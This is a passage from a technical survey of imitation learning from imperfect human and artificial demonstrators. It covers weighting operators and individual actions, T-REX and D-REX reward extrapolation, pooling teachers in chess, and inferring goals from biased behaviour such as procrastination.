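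Mandlekar and colleagues also added the worse operators' 100 demonstrations to the better operators' 100. On Square, plain cloning fell from 58.7% to 46.7%, but cloning with memory rose from 66.0% to 73.3%. Adding the okay operators' demonstrations instead gave cloning with memory a similar 74.0%. These gains are not much larger than the variation between training runs, but they suggest that a beginner's demonstrations can be worth keeping. An expert's are still more useful, since 200 demonstrations from the one proficient operator gave 84.0%.

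Yang and colleagues discarded parts of recordings rather than all of an operator's data. They used rules to label each action as good or bad, and kept only stretches with at least N good actions in a row. On a task of sweeping a block to a target, raising N from 2 to 10 increased the expert share of the selected data from 22.7% to 84.3%, and the success rate of plain cloning rose from 53.3% to 94.7%.

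Evidence from outside robotics also supports some form of selection or ranking. In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) studied students' decisions in a tutoring program and records of clinical care. Adding poorer examples without ranking their quality made the learned policies worse, but ranking them made the extra data useful.

### Inferring who is reliable

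A gentler alternative is to keep every demonstration but give better teachers more influence. If w_i is the weight of operator i, the cloning objective becomes

−Σ w_i log π(a_t | s_t)

over every step by every operator. Giving someone a weight of zero is the same as discarding their recordings. If nobody has graded the operators, the system has to estimate the weights from the recordings themselves.

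Suppose Ana and Ben repeatedly choose which of two handles a robot should grasp, and only one handle is right each time. Ana is right with probability p and Ben with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

which we can rearrange as

2A − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

If they agree 74% of the time, the right-hand side is 0.48. Ana could be right 90% of the time and Ben 80%, or the other way round, so their rate of agreement alone is not enough to work out how reliable each of them is.

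A third operator, Cara, can settle the matter. Suppose she agrees with Ana 66% of the time and with Ben 62%, which gives products of 0.32 and 0.24. Then

(2p − 1)² = (0.48 × 0.32)/0.24 = 0.64

so 2p − 1 = 0.8 and Ana is right 90% of the time. The other equations give 80% for Ben and 70% for Cara. The same rates of agreement would also fit operators who were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the system must assume that they are right more often than not. It also has to assume that their mistakes are independent and that each situation has only one right action. The table shows what happens when these last two assumptions fail.

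| What the operators do | Ana and Ben agree | Each agrees with Cara | Inferred reliability of Ana, Ben and Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben make the same mistakes and are right 70% of the time; Cara is right 90% of the time | 100% | 66% | 100%, 100% and 66% |
| Both handles work; Ana and Ben always use the left one and Cara the right | 100% | 0% | 100%, 100% and 0% |

In the first row, the system ranks the best operator last because the other two share a bad habit. In the second, it rates Cara as always wrong, although her choice is as good as the others'. Using these estimates as weights would reinforce the bad habit or discard a valid method.

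Practical methods make similar assumptions about what bad actions look like. Pan and colleagues describe two earlier methods, ILEED and VILD. ILEED estimates each person's expertise in different situations but treats poor actions as random choices. VILD treats a poor action as the best action with some corruption that depends on the person. Neither assumption fits an office worker who always converts her receipts.

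Pan and colleagues' own method, which uses a mixture of one good and one poor policy, does allow bad actions to follow a pattern. However, it requires some steps that only the good policy could have produced and others that only the poor one could have.

Pan and colleagues used artificial demonstrators instead of people. They trained a policy for a simulated robot and saved an early, poor version and a final, good one. They then created six demonstrators by mixing 5,000 steps from the two versions in different proportions. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the poor version scored about 1,270 and the good one about 6,770.

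| Score on Ant | Good steps: 10% to 90%, depending on the demonstrator | Good steps: 5% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 1,342 | 1,473 |
| ILEED | 1,428 | 1,377 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 6,085 | 5,932 |

These are large improvements, but Pan and colleagues' learner could also practise in the simulator, using its estimate of how good each step was as a reward, while plain cloning and ILEED could not practise. Practice also helped correct the estimates. For a two-legged robot in the harder test, only 43% of the steps the method initially labelled as good were good. After practice and relabelling, the figure was 92%.

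Pan and colleagues also gave the method the true average share of good steps, although it is described as learning from "unknown expertise". During practice, the method keeps the top-scoring fraction k of the recorded steps as good examples, and they set k to this true share. In the harder test, where the true share was 10%, setting k to 20% reduced the score on Ant from 5,932 to 1,757, while setting it to 5% gave 5,888. A low guess therefore seems safer when the true share is unknown.

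### Weighting single actions

Giving all of a person's demonstrations the same weight is crude, because an expert sometimes misses a grasp and a beginner usually gets most of a task right. Discarding a whole recording because it contains a mistake may also discard a useful recovery, which can protect the learner from compounding error.

*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses such recoveries to find the mistakes. Its method, ReTVL, needs someone to mark when an operator begins to correct an error, such as the start of a second attempt to pick up a spoon. Marking took an average of 43 seconds per recording. Three annotators placed the marks within about 0.2 seconds of each other on average, but agreed less on when the mistake began or the recovery ended. ReTVL therefore trains only on the start of the correction.

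ReTVL then trains a value function, which estimates how far the task has progressed from recent camera images. Away from the marks, the target is simply the fraction of the recording that has passed. Around a mark, the value should fall as things go wrong and rise as the operator recovers. ReTVL enforces this by comparing pairs of moments, with a loss of

−w log σ((V₊ − V₋)/0.1)

where V₊ is the value of the moment that should score higher, V₋ is the value of the other, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The weight w becomes smaller further from the mark. If V₊ is 0.5 and V₋ is 0.4, the loss is 0.31w. If the values are the wrong way round, it is 1.31w.

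The last step is to clone the demonstrations in short stretches, weighting each one by how much the value rises during it. An average rise gets a weight of about 0.5, the largest rises get 1, and stretches at least two standard deviations below average get 0. The policy therefore learns little from the missed grasp and much more from the recovery.

Qin and colleagues tested ReTVL on a real robot arm with recordings from human operators. They compared it with plain cloning and with weights from their own version of the value function in π∗0.6, which estimates progress without using the marks. Each policy had 20 attempts at each task.

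| Success rate (%) | Plain cloning | Weights from progress alone | ReTVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60 | 65 | 85 |
| Stack blocks | 45 | 80 | 95 |
| Fold a towel | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| Put an object in a drawer | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Average | 41 | 63 | 80 |

With 20 attempts, a 15-point difference on one task is only three successes, but ReTVL came first on all four tasks. It also gave the bad actions in a separate set of recordings an average weight of 0.11, compared with 0.54 when the weights were based on progress alone. This makes it more likely that the improvement came from ignoring mistakes.

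This is the most direct evidence here for weighting individual actions in human recordings. But Qin and colleagues do not say whether the operators made their mistakes naturally or on purpose. They also left out several kinds of error when marking retries, including collisions, failed corrections and irreversible mistakes.

The method depends on the operator noticing the mistake. In the expense example, the worker's return from the "Mileage" page would be easy to mark as a correction, but she never corrects her conversion of the receipt to a PDF, so there would be nothing to mark.

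### Explaining what was wrong

A low weight reduces an action's influence on the learner but doesn't indicate what to do instead. Yang and colleagues tried to supply this information in words. For each recorded action, a program generated a critique that gave the current stage of the task, whether the action was good, and how to adjust the movement. For example, a critique might tell the robot to align the peg with the hole, explain that the last action had moved it out of line, and recommend tilting it upwards.

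They trained a small language model to predict these critiques from situations and actions in both good and poor recordings. The policy itself copied only expert recordings, but had a second objective. If C(a) measures how badly the language model predicts the expert's critique when the action is a, the training objective is

imitation error + λ max(0, C(policy's action) − C(expert's action))

where λ controls the strength of the penalty. The policy therefore pays a penalty if its action would deserve a noticeably different critique from the expert's. The language model is needed only for training.

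Across five training runs, the critiques raised the average success of plain cloning from 54.8% to 80.4% on putting a lid on a box, and from 34.4% to 47.2% on pushing blocks. They made little difference to peg insertion (66.4% to 67.2%), which needs finer control. On the block task, replacing plain cloning with a diffusion policy helped much more than adding critiques, as one would expect if averaging between routes was the main problem.

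The accuracy of the critiques mattered more than their wording. When Yang and colleagues shuffled the critiques among the box recordings, success fell to 55.6%, about the same as with no critiques. Critiques from o4-mini, an older OpenAI model that could see images of the scene, gave 55.2%. Its judgements of whether an action was good matched those of the rule-based program only 46.1% of the time. Current models may do better. Replacing the sentences with categories that carried the same information raised success on the box task slightly, to 82.0%, but lowered it on six of the eight tasks.

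The results therefore depend on a program that can already recognise a good action. Someone had to write rules about object distances, gripper positions and the stages of each task, which is close to the work that teaching by demonstration is supposed to avoid. The imperfect recordings came from policies ranging from expert-like to random, which Yang and colleagues call "behavior policies". The experiment therefore gives little direct evidence about ordinary human mistakes.

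### Why artificial mistakes can mislead

Robomimic gives a reason to be cautious about testing on artificial mistakes. For the Lift and Can tasks, Mandlekar and colleagues also generated data by training a policy with reinforcement learning and recording versions of it from different stages of training. Pan and colleagues made their demonstrators in much the same way. The table compares plain behavioural cloning with BCQ on the machine-generated data and on the human recordings.

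| Success rate (%) | Plain cloning | BCQ |
|---|---|---|
| Lift, machine-generated | 65.3 | 91.3 |
| Can, machine-generated | 64.7 | 75.3 |
| Lift, six human operators | 100 | 100 |
| Can, six human operators | 86.0 | 62.7 |
| Square, six human operators | 52.7 | 14.0 |

BCQ was clearly better on machine-generated data of mixed quality but clearly worse on human data for the Can and Square tasks, so anyone who tested only on the machine-generated data would have recommended the wrong method for learning from people.

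BCQ performed poorly even when the difference between good and bad human actions was obvious. One operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions on Can, placing the can correctly in one and deliberately throwing it out of the bin in the other. BCQ succeeded 44.7% of the time, compared with 64.0% for plain cloning and 75.3% for IRIS, the best of the six methods.

One possible reason is that when people make mistakes, their next actions depend on what has just happened. A person who misses a grasp, for example, may hesitate, back away and try again. In Pan and colleagues' artificial data, each step comes from either the good policy or the bad one, with no such sequence of error and recovery. However, the human and machine-generated recordings in robomimic also differ in number and in the range of situations they cover, so the comparison does not establish which difference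 caused the reversal.

Robomimic's recordings would make a good test for methods that infer expertise. Researchers could use Pan and colleagues' method to estimate the six operators' skill without giving it their grades, then check whether it ranked the two beginners below the two experts.

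## D-REX: learning to do better than the demonstrator

Weighting teachers by skill helps a learner copy their best actions, but gives it no way to improve on them. To improve on them, the learner must work out what makes one attempt better than another and then do more of it. Suppose a robot has recordings of three clumsy walks that cover 1, 2 and 4 metres in the same time, and someone ranks the longer walks higher. A score based on distance matches this ranking and also rates a 10-metre walk above all three recordings, so the robot can practise until it manages one.

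### T-REX: fitting a reward to a ranking

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) call their version of this idea T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes a nearly optimal teacher, so the learner ends up performing about as well as the teacher. T-REX instead learns a reward function that explains why some demonstrations rank above others.

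A neural network gives each situation s a reward r(s), and the total for an attempt is R = Σ r(s). The probability that attempt B is better than attempt A is

P(B better than A) = exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

and T-REX adjusts the network to minimise −Σ log P over the ranked pairs. If the robot's reward is 1 point per metre, the 4-metre walk beats the 2-metre walk with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. At 2 points per metre the probability is 0.98, which fits the ranking better. A reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, gives every pair a probability of one half and fits the ranking badly.

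T-REX compares short clips from the ranked attempts, so 12 demonstrations can supply thousands of training pairs. Some pairs are mislabelled because a good attempt can include a bad stretch. Finally, T-REX trains a policy on the fitted reward by reinforcement learning.

Brown and colleagues mostly used artificial demonstrators. They saved versions of a reinforcement learning agent at different stages of its training, recorded each version and ranked the recordings by their true scores. For five Atari games they used recordings of novice human players, also ranked by score.

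| Task | Demonstrator | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, a running robot (distance) | Part-trained agent | 12.5 | 46.9 |
| Ant, a four-legged robot (distance) | Part-trained agent | 54.6 | 7.3 |
| Breakout | Part-trained agent | 32 | 221 |
| Pong | Part-trained agent | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | Part-trained agent | 13,235 | 0 |
| Q*bert | Human novices | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | Human novices | 470 | 1,092 |
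| Video Pinball | Human novices | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Ms Pacman | Human novices | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Human novices | 2,600 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games with artificial demonstrators, and in three of five with human ones. The Atari scores overstate its typical performance because they come from the best of three training runs. T-REX failed at Hero, Ms Pacman and Montezuma's Revenge, which all require the player to navigate a maze while balancing several objectives.

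A high score doesn't always mean that T-REX learned an accurate reward. In Q*bert, the agent trained on artificial demonstrations scored over 32,000 by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. The fitted reward matched the true score poorly in that game, so the high score may have been luck.

Ranking by true score also gives the learner information that a person might not have. Brown and colleagues asked online workers to judge pairs of the artificial demonstrations, and took the most common of six answers for each pair. These judgements matched the true ranking between 59% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It succeeded at Beam Rider with 63% of the pairs in the right order and failed at Pong with 80%, so success did not depend only on the accuracy of the ranking.

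### D-REX: making worse demonstrations on purpose

Ranking is tedious, and it is difficult when all the demonstrations are about equally good. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, produce the ranking without a human judge. Their method, D-REX, works as follows:

1. Clone the teacher.
2. Run the clone many times, replacing its chosen action with a random one a fraction ε of the time. Repeat this for several values of ε.
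3. Rank the runs by ε, with the least noisy first.
4. Fit a reward to this ranking with the T-REX formula, and train a policy on that reward.

Suppose the clone chooses the best action with probability β in every situation and has many actions to choose from. The share of bad actions is then about

1 − β(1 − ε)

If β is 0.6, the clone acts badly 40% of the time without noise, 70% of the time at ε = 0.5, and almost always at ε = 1. In nine simulated tasks, performance did fall fairly steadily as noise increased.

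The noise helps D-REX identify which features matter. Features that become rarer as noise increases tend to get a positive reward, and those that become more common get a negative one. Features that are equally common at every noise level get no reward.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The table shows results for the seven Atari games, including those of an agent that Brown and colleagues trained by giving it 1 point for every moment it stayed in the game.

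| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward for survival only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q*bert, the survival agent also beat the best demonstration, so much of D-REX's gain there could come from learning to stay alive. D-REX's Q*bert score depends on a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence that D-REX learned more than survival, because a player can survive indefinitely in both games by doing nothing, and the survival agent scored almost zero.

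All the demonstrators were partially trained agents, and the scores again come from the best of three training runs. A successor to D-REX, *Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (SSRR), estimates how performance changes with noise instead of using only the order of the runs. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) reports that a table-tennis robot trained this way significantly exceeded its human demonstrator. In simulation, the correlation between the learned and true rewards was about 0.95, compared with 0.75 for earlier work.

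### When extrapolation works

Let J* be the highest total reward that any policy can earn, and J_D the teacher's average. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues prove that the learner beats the teacher if

J* − J_D > d + 2e/(1 − γ)

where e is the largest error in the learned reward for any situation, γ is the discount on later rewards, and d measures how far the learner's behaviour is from the best possible. Suppose the best policy earns 100 points, γ is 0.99 and d is zero. If e is 0.01, the last term is 2, and the guarantee covers any teacher who earns less than 98 points. If e is 0.2, the last term is 40, and it covers only teachers who earn less than 60. A poor teacher is therefore easier to beat, provided that the learner can still infer what she wants.

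*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) states a stricter condition, that methods such as T-REX and D-REX assume the data already contains near-optimal behaviour. T-REX's own results contradict this. Its best HalfCheetah demonstration covered a distance of 12.5, while an agent trained on the true reward covered 199. The 2025 paper concerns a different kind of imperfect teacher, who is competent but constrained, such as a person who has to steer a robot arm one direction at a time when it can move in several at once.

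The term e is the hard part of the theorem because it covers every situation, including those that no demonstration reached, and nobody can measure it without knowing the true reward. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem by steering the policy toward situations with a high learned reward, even if their true reward is low. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found that training on a wrongly inferred reward moves a policy into situations outside the data, where it earns a high learned reward but a low true one. Irrelevant features, errors in the preferences and missing information about the situation all made wrong inferences more likely. Pan and colleagues make the related objection that T-REX and D-REX keep the learned reward fixed while the policy moves into unfamiliar situations.

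D-REX also needs the noise it adds to produce the right kinds of failure. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) points out that a robot acting at random stays in place on average, while one walking backwards does even worse. If the noisy runs include no backward walking, a reward for speed in either direction would explain the ranking just as well as a reward for moving forward.

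### How D-REX can reward a habit

Noise can make D-REX treat a harmless habit as a goal. When the office worker files expense claims, she converts every receipt to a PDF, and so does her clone. Suppose the conversion takes five correct clicks in a row, and a random click is always wrong. The clone completes it with probability (1 − ε)⁵, which is 90% when ε is 0.02, 24% when ε is 0.25 and 3% when ε is 0.5. PDFs are therefore much more common in the runs that D-REX ranks highly.

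A reward of 5 points per PDF would explain much of this ranking, because it gives a run with one PDF a 99.3% chance of being better than a run with none. Submitted claims also become rarer as noise increases, but the ranking doesn't show that the submission matters and the PDF doesn't. If D-REX learns this reward, an agent can earn 100 points by converting 20 receipts and submitting nothing, which is worse than the few wasted clicks that plain cloning would have produced.

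A person could correct this in T-REX by ranking a quick claim without a PDF above a slow claim with one. But someone would first have to record a claim without a PDF.

Brown and colleagues found a similar fault in Atari. The learned reward often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and the agent sometimes stayed at the start screen indefinitely to collect it. They fixed this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them below all the others. This was sensible, but it means that D-REX used a little human judgement. They acknowledge that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky settings.

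More demonstrations do not help if the wrong feature always appears with the intended one. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of getting the coin, and the difference shows only when someone moves the coin.

### Pooling teachers to remove independent errors

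A learner can also beat each of its teachers by combining them, without extrapolating at all. Suppose five teachers choose between two answers, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The result depends on both the teachers' accuracy and the independence of their errors.

| Teachers | One teacher is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
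|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 70% accurate | 70% | 84% | 98% |
| Independent, 40% accurate | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| All share the same beliefs, 70% accurate | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the last row, the teachers are all wrong on the same 30% of questions, so the majority repeats every one of their mistakes.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested pooling on chess. They trained neural networks to continue the written record of a game, using human games from the public site Lichess. Each network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. It received the moves and result of each game, but no ratings, board images or rules.

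Like other cloned policies, such a network imitates blunders about as often as people make them. A setting called temperature, written τ, changes that. If p_i is the predicted probability of move i, the network plays it with probability

p_i^(1/τ) / Σ p_j^(1/τ)

Suppose half the players play the good move, 30% make one blunder and 20% make another. At τ = 1, the network plays the good move half the time. At τ = 0.25, it does so 87% of the time. As τ approaches zero, it always plays the most common move, which amounts to taking a vote among the players.

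At a temperature of τ = 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although Zhang and colleagues elsewhere put the 1000 network nearer 1450. Each network's rating comes from 300 games against a chess program. The low temperature was essential because at τ = 1, an ideal imitator's expected score is the average of its teachers' scores. It therefore cannot beat the best teacher if all the teachers contribute equally to every situation.

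The improvement was concentrated in a few positions, as we would expect if the network was avoiding blunders. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning for the network with the 1000 cap from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, but by more than 5 percentage points in some positions.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who does the same. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the moves became less varied as the rating cap rose. This fits their explanation, but three networks are not enough to confirm it.

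### What later work adds

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using simulated experts who wrote about invented people and places. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of the questions correctly. Only about 20 experts agreed on each right answer, so a strict majority vote would have failed, but the other 80 spread their errors over many wrong answers.

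A model can learn the truth from a group of experts even when most of them share a misconception, if those who know better write more about the subject. Suppose eight clerks wrongly believe the old £50 limit on dinners still applies and two know the current rule. If each records five claims, 80% of the recordings are wrong. If the eight record one claim each and the two record 20 each, 40 of the 48 are right, and the most common action is correct. In Abreu and colleagues' simulation, this kind of specialisation gave nearly perfect accuracy with enough experts, even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

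Their third experiment used questions whose answers no single expert knew. For example, one expert might know which company a person works for, and another where that company is based. A simple shortcut answered 20% of these questions correctly. The model answered 34%, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. The facts and the experts' errors were artificial, so the results show what is possible more than how often it happens with real people.

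### Where the improvement comes from

The chess networks improved on their teachers using only the game records. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors does not show that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. They also describe AlphaZero, which learned by reinforcement learning and far surpassed earlier champion programs. Because AlphaZero was rewarded for winning, it could learn whether a move worked even if no person would have played it.

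The other methods fall between these two.

| Method | How it decides what is better | Practises after the demonstrations? |
|---|---|---|
| Low-temperature chess network | The most common move | No |
| D-REX | Less added noise | Yes |
| T-REX | A ranking by score or by people | Yes |
| π∗0.6 | Success, and how long it took | Yes |
| AlphaZero | Winning | Yes, and uses no demonstrations |

T-REX's rankings usually came from the game's score, so in most of its results it had some help from an added reward. The test with online workers shows that T-REX could do without this help in some games. D-REX uses no outside information about which behaviour is better, apart from the four recordings of doing nothing, but it needs practice, which shows it what each action leads to. In Atari it used 50 million frames of play, in games that it could restart after every failure.

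Researchers can also use recorded rewards to try to train an agent that outperforms the recorded attempts. Zhang and colleagues mention Decision Transformer, which is trained on attempts labelled with their results and can then be given a target result above the best in the data. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a suboptimal expert as one who earns less than the maximum possible reward. Under that definition, checking whether a learner has outperformed its teacher requires a reward that is independent of the teacher's behaviour.

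An outside reward can correct a habit that every teacher shares, such as converting to PDF, but only if it measures the right thing. If the finance site accepted receipts older than 90 days and the finance department refused them a week later, a reward for every claim the site accepts would encourage an agent to submit them.

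## The procrastinating teacher: inferring goals from biased behaviour

A learner can detect a teacher's bad habit from a ranking or an outside reward, but often it has only her behaviour to go on. To infer her goal from that, it needs a model of her mistakes. Standard inverse reinforcement learning allows only for random errors, so it treats whatever she does regularly as something she wants. It would conclude that a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit wants to smoke. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives this example and presents a learner that also allows for false beliefs and lapses of willpower.

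### A walk past the doughnut shop

In their main example, Alice is looking for somewhere to eat. A doughnut shop has one branch near her starting point and another beside the shortest route to a vegetarian café. Alice sets off along that route but eats at the second branch instead. She should have gone to the nearer branch if she wanted doughnuts, or kept walking if she wanted the café.

| What the learner assumes | What would explain the walk | What Alice prefers |
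|---|---|---|
| She plans well and knows that both branches are open and identical | A random error | Unclear from one walk |
| She plans well but may be misinformed | She didn't know the nearer branch was open | Doughnuts |
| She discounts the future inconsistently | She gave in to temptation on the way to the café | The café |

The last row relies on hyperbolic discounting, a model from psychology and economics in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value. The constant k sets how strongly the person discounts. Someone who discounts this way would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 she takes the $100.

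Suppose k is 1, delays are in minutes, a doughnut is worth 4 to Alice and a meal at the café is worth 10. At the start, the nearer branch is two minutes away, the second branch three and the café five.

| Discounted value | Nearer branch | Second branch | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 |
| At the door of the second branch | Behind her | 4/1 = 4.00 | 10/3 ≈ 3.33 |

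Alice sets off for the café and ends up with a doughnut, although the café is worth two and a half times as much to her. With these distances, she would take this walk only if the café were worth between 8 and 12. If it were worth less than 8, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut branch, and if it were worth more than 12, she would resist the second branch and continue to the café.

Evans and colleagues call Alice "naive" because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth has the same tastes but is "sophisticated". She knows she would stop at the second branch, so she takes a longer route that avoids it. If the detour brings her to the café in six minutes, the café is worth 10/7, or about 1.43, which is still more than the nearer doughnut.

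Their learner considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates, planning types and amounts of random error. Like Cohen and colleagues' imitator, it favours those that predict the observed steps well, so it infers the goal and the bias together. From Alice's walk and the fact that she knew the area, it inferred that she was either acting very randomly or was naive and preferred the café, though not by too much.

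### How people explained the same walks

Nobody can check these conclusions against Alice's real tastes, because she doesn't exist. Evans and colleagues compared them with people's judgements instead.

They first showed 120 people either Alice's walk or Beth's, after two earlier outings that suggested she liked the café. People rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's.

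In a second experiment, 71 people saw one of the walks without the earlier outings and wrote their own explanations. This time the walker might also be misinformed. For example, some people suggested that Beth had headed for a noodle shop, found it closed and carried on to the café. The learner and the participants had the same top three explanations for each walk, and both ranked false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation. This makes sense because temptation explains Alice's walk only if the value of the café falls within a narrow range.

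In the third experiment, 50 people saw three outings by the same person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, taking the same detour as Beth. The learner inferred a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants thought so. A learner without inconsistent discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the detour as a random error.

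The match between 59% and 54% is less impressive than it looks, because the first figure is one learner's degree of confidence and the second is the share of votes in a 27 to 23 split. The explanations in the other two experiments are better evidence that people take temptation and ignorance into account. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard than human opinion for judging such systems.

### How a bias becomes a preference

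The usual alternative is the noisy-rational model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It gives the probability of action a in situation s as

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), summing over all actions b

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the teacher can expect after taking action a. The rationality parameter β is zero for someone who acts at random, and very large for someone who almost always takes the best action. With only two actions,

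P(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_a − Q_b)))

If a is better by 3 points and β is 1, the teacher chooses it 95% of the time. The model therefore handles slips well, since they are usually rare and become rarer the more points they lose.

It works badly when the teacher procrastinates. Suppose that every evening the office worker either files an expense claim or puts it off, and that each evening is a separate choice for simplicity. Filing takes effort worth −2 to her and brings money worth 3 four days later, so it is worth 1 point overall. Putting it off is worth 0. If she discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per day, the money counts for only a fifth of its value when she decides. Filing then feels worth 3/5 − 2 = −1.4, and with β = 1 she puts it off 80% of the time.

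A noisy-rational learner that does not allow for discounting would infer that putting the claim off is better by ln(0.8/0.2)/β, which is 1.39 points if β is 1 and 0.69 if β is 2. No positive value of β gives the right answer, which is that filing is better by 1 point. Observing more evenings only makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer, as more rounds did with the user who always left out the space in her numbered list.

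Evans and colleagues keep the same exponential rule but apply it to the person's discounted values. A learner that did this in this example, and knew k, β and the effort involved, would correctly infer that the money is worth 3.

### Can behaviour alone separate goals from flaws?

Evans and colleagues chose in advance which biases their learner would consider. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that some such choice is unavoidable. They describe a person as a reward function R together with a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, ignorance and bias. Their argument has four premises:

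1. An observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R), and never p or R separately.
2. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two.
3. A preference for simple explanations does not rule out absurd pairs of planner and reward.
4. The pair that people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones.

They conclude that even a learner who knew what a person would do in every situation could not work out what she wants without further assumptions, which they call normative assumptions.

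What the worker says is also part of her behaviour, whether she says "I keep meaning to file these", ranks her evenings, or explains her reasons as she works. Armstrong and Mindermann define π as what she does in every situation, so it already includes these statements, and a learner still has to assume that she is usually sincere. Most people would grant that modest assumption, but no amount of watching her can establish it.

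Evidence about how the teacher reaches her decisions might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice at a poker table with a full house that loses only if Bob holds the last two tens. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be going by his confidence. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to match the bet. An observer who saw which calculation she performed could tell which goal she had, provided they knew what each step in her head referred to.

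Any reward can fit any behaviour if the learner considers every possible planner, because some planner ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Few people would accept such a planner as a description of anybody. If a learner considers only planners of the kinds in Evans and colleagues' study, most rewards no longer fit. Beth's detour, for example, is hard to explain if she knows the area and prefers doughnuts. A learner therefore has to restrict the planners somehow, but the proof doesn't show how tightly.

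Simplicity does not rule out the absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward, and they give three absurd pairs whose programs are almost as short as possible.

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward |
| 1 for each action the person in fact takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
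| −1 for each action the person in fact takes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

Any pair that fits the behaviour has to contain enough information to generate it, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The absurd pairs are only a few instructions longer than that program.

A more troubling case reverses both parts of a reasonable pair of goal and planner. Suppose the worker wants to file her claims but procrastinates. The reversed explanation is that she wants to leave them unfiled and her planner works against that goal. It predicts exactly the same behaviour and takes only two extra minus signs to write down. An assistant that acted on it would try to stop her from ever filing.

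Even two minus signs can make the reversed pair longer to write down, however. If they added ten bits, and each extra bit halved the prior probability, the reversed pair would start out 1,024 times less likely than the reasonable one. But the lengths depend on the programming language, and in some languages the reversed pair might be shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and note that their theorem is false in some contrived languages. They show that simplicity cannot be relied on to pick the right pair, but not that it will pick a wrong one.

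How an assistant divides behaviour between reward and planner matters a great deal, because it will pursue the inferred reward and discard the planner. This also answers the objection that the same trick would undermine physics, since one can always move the content of a law of nature into the starting conditions. A physicist who only wants predictions can use either version.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex, and they support this informally. A full account of human bias would have to include details such as why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. And nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting goals from behaviour, despite a very long search.

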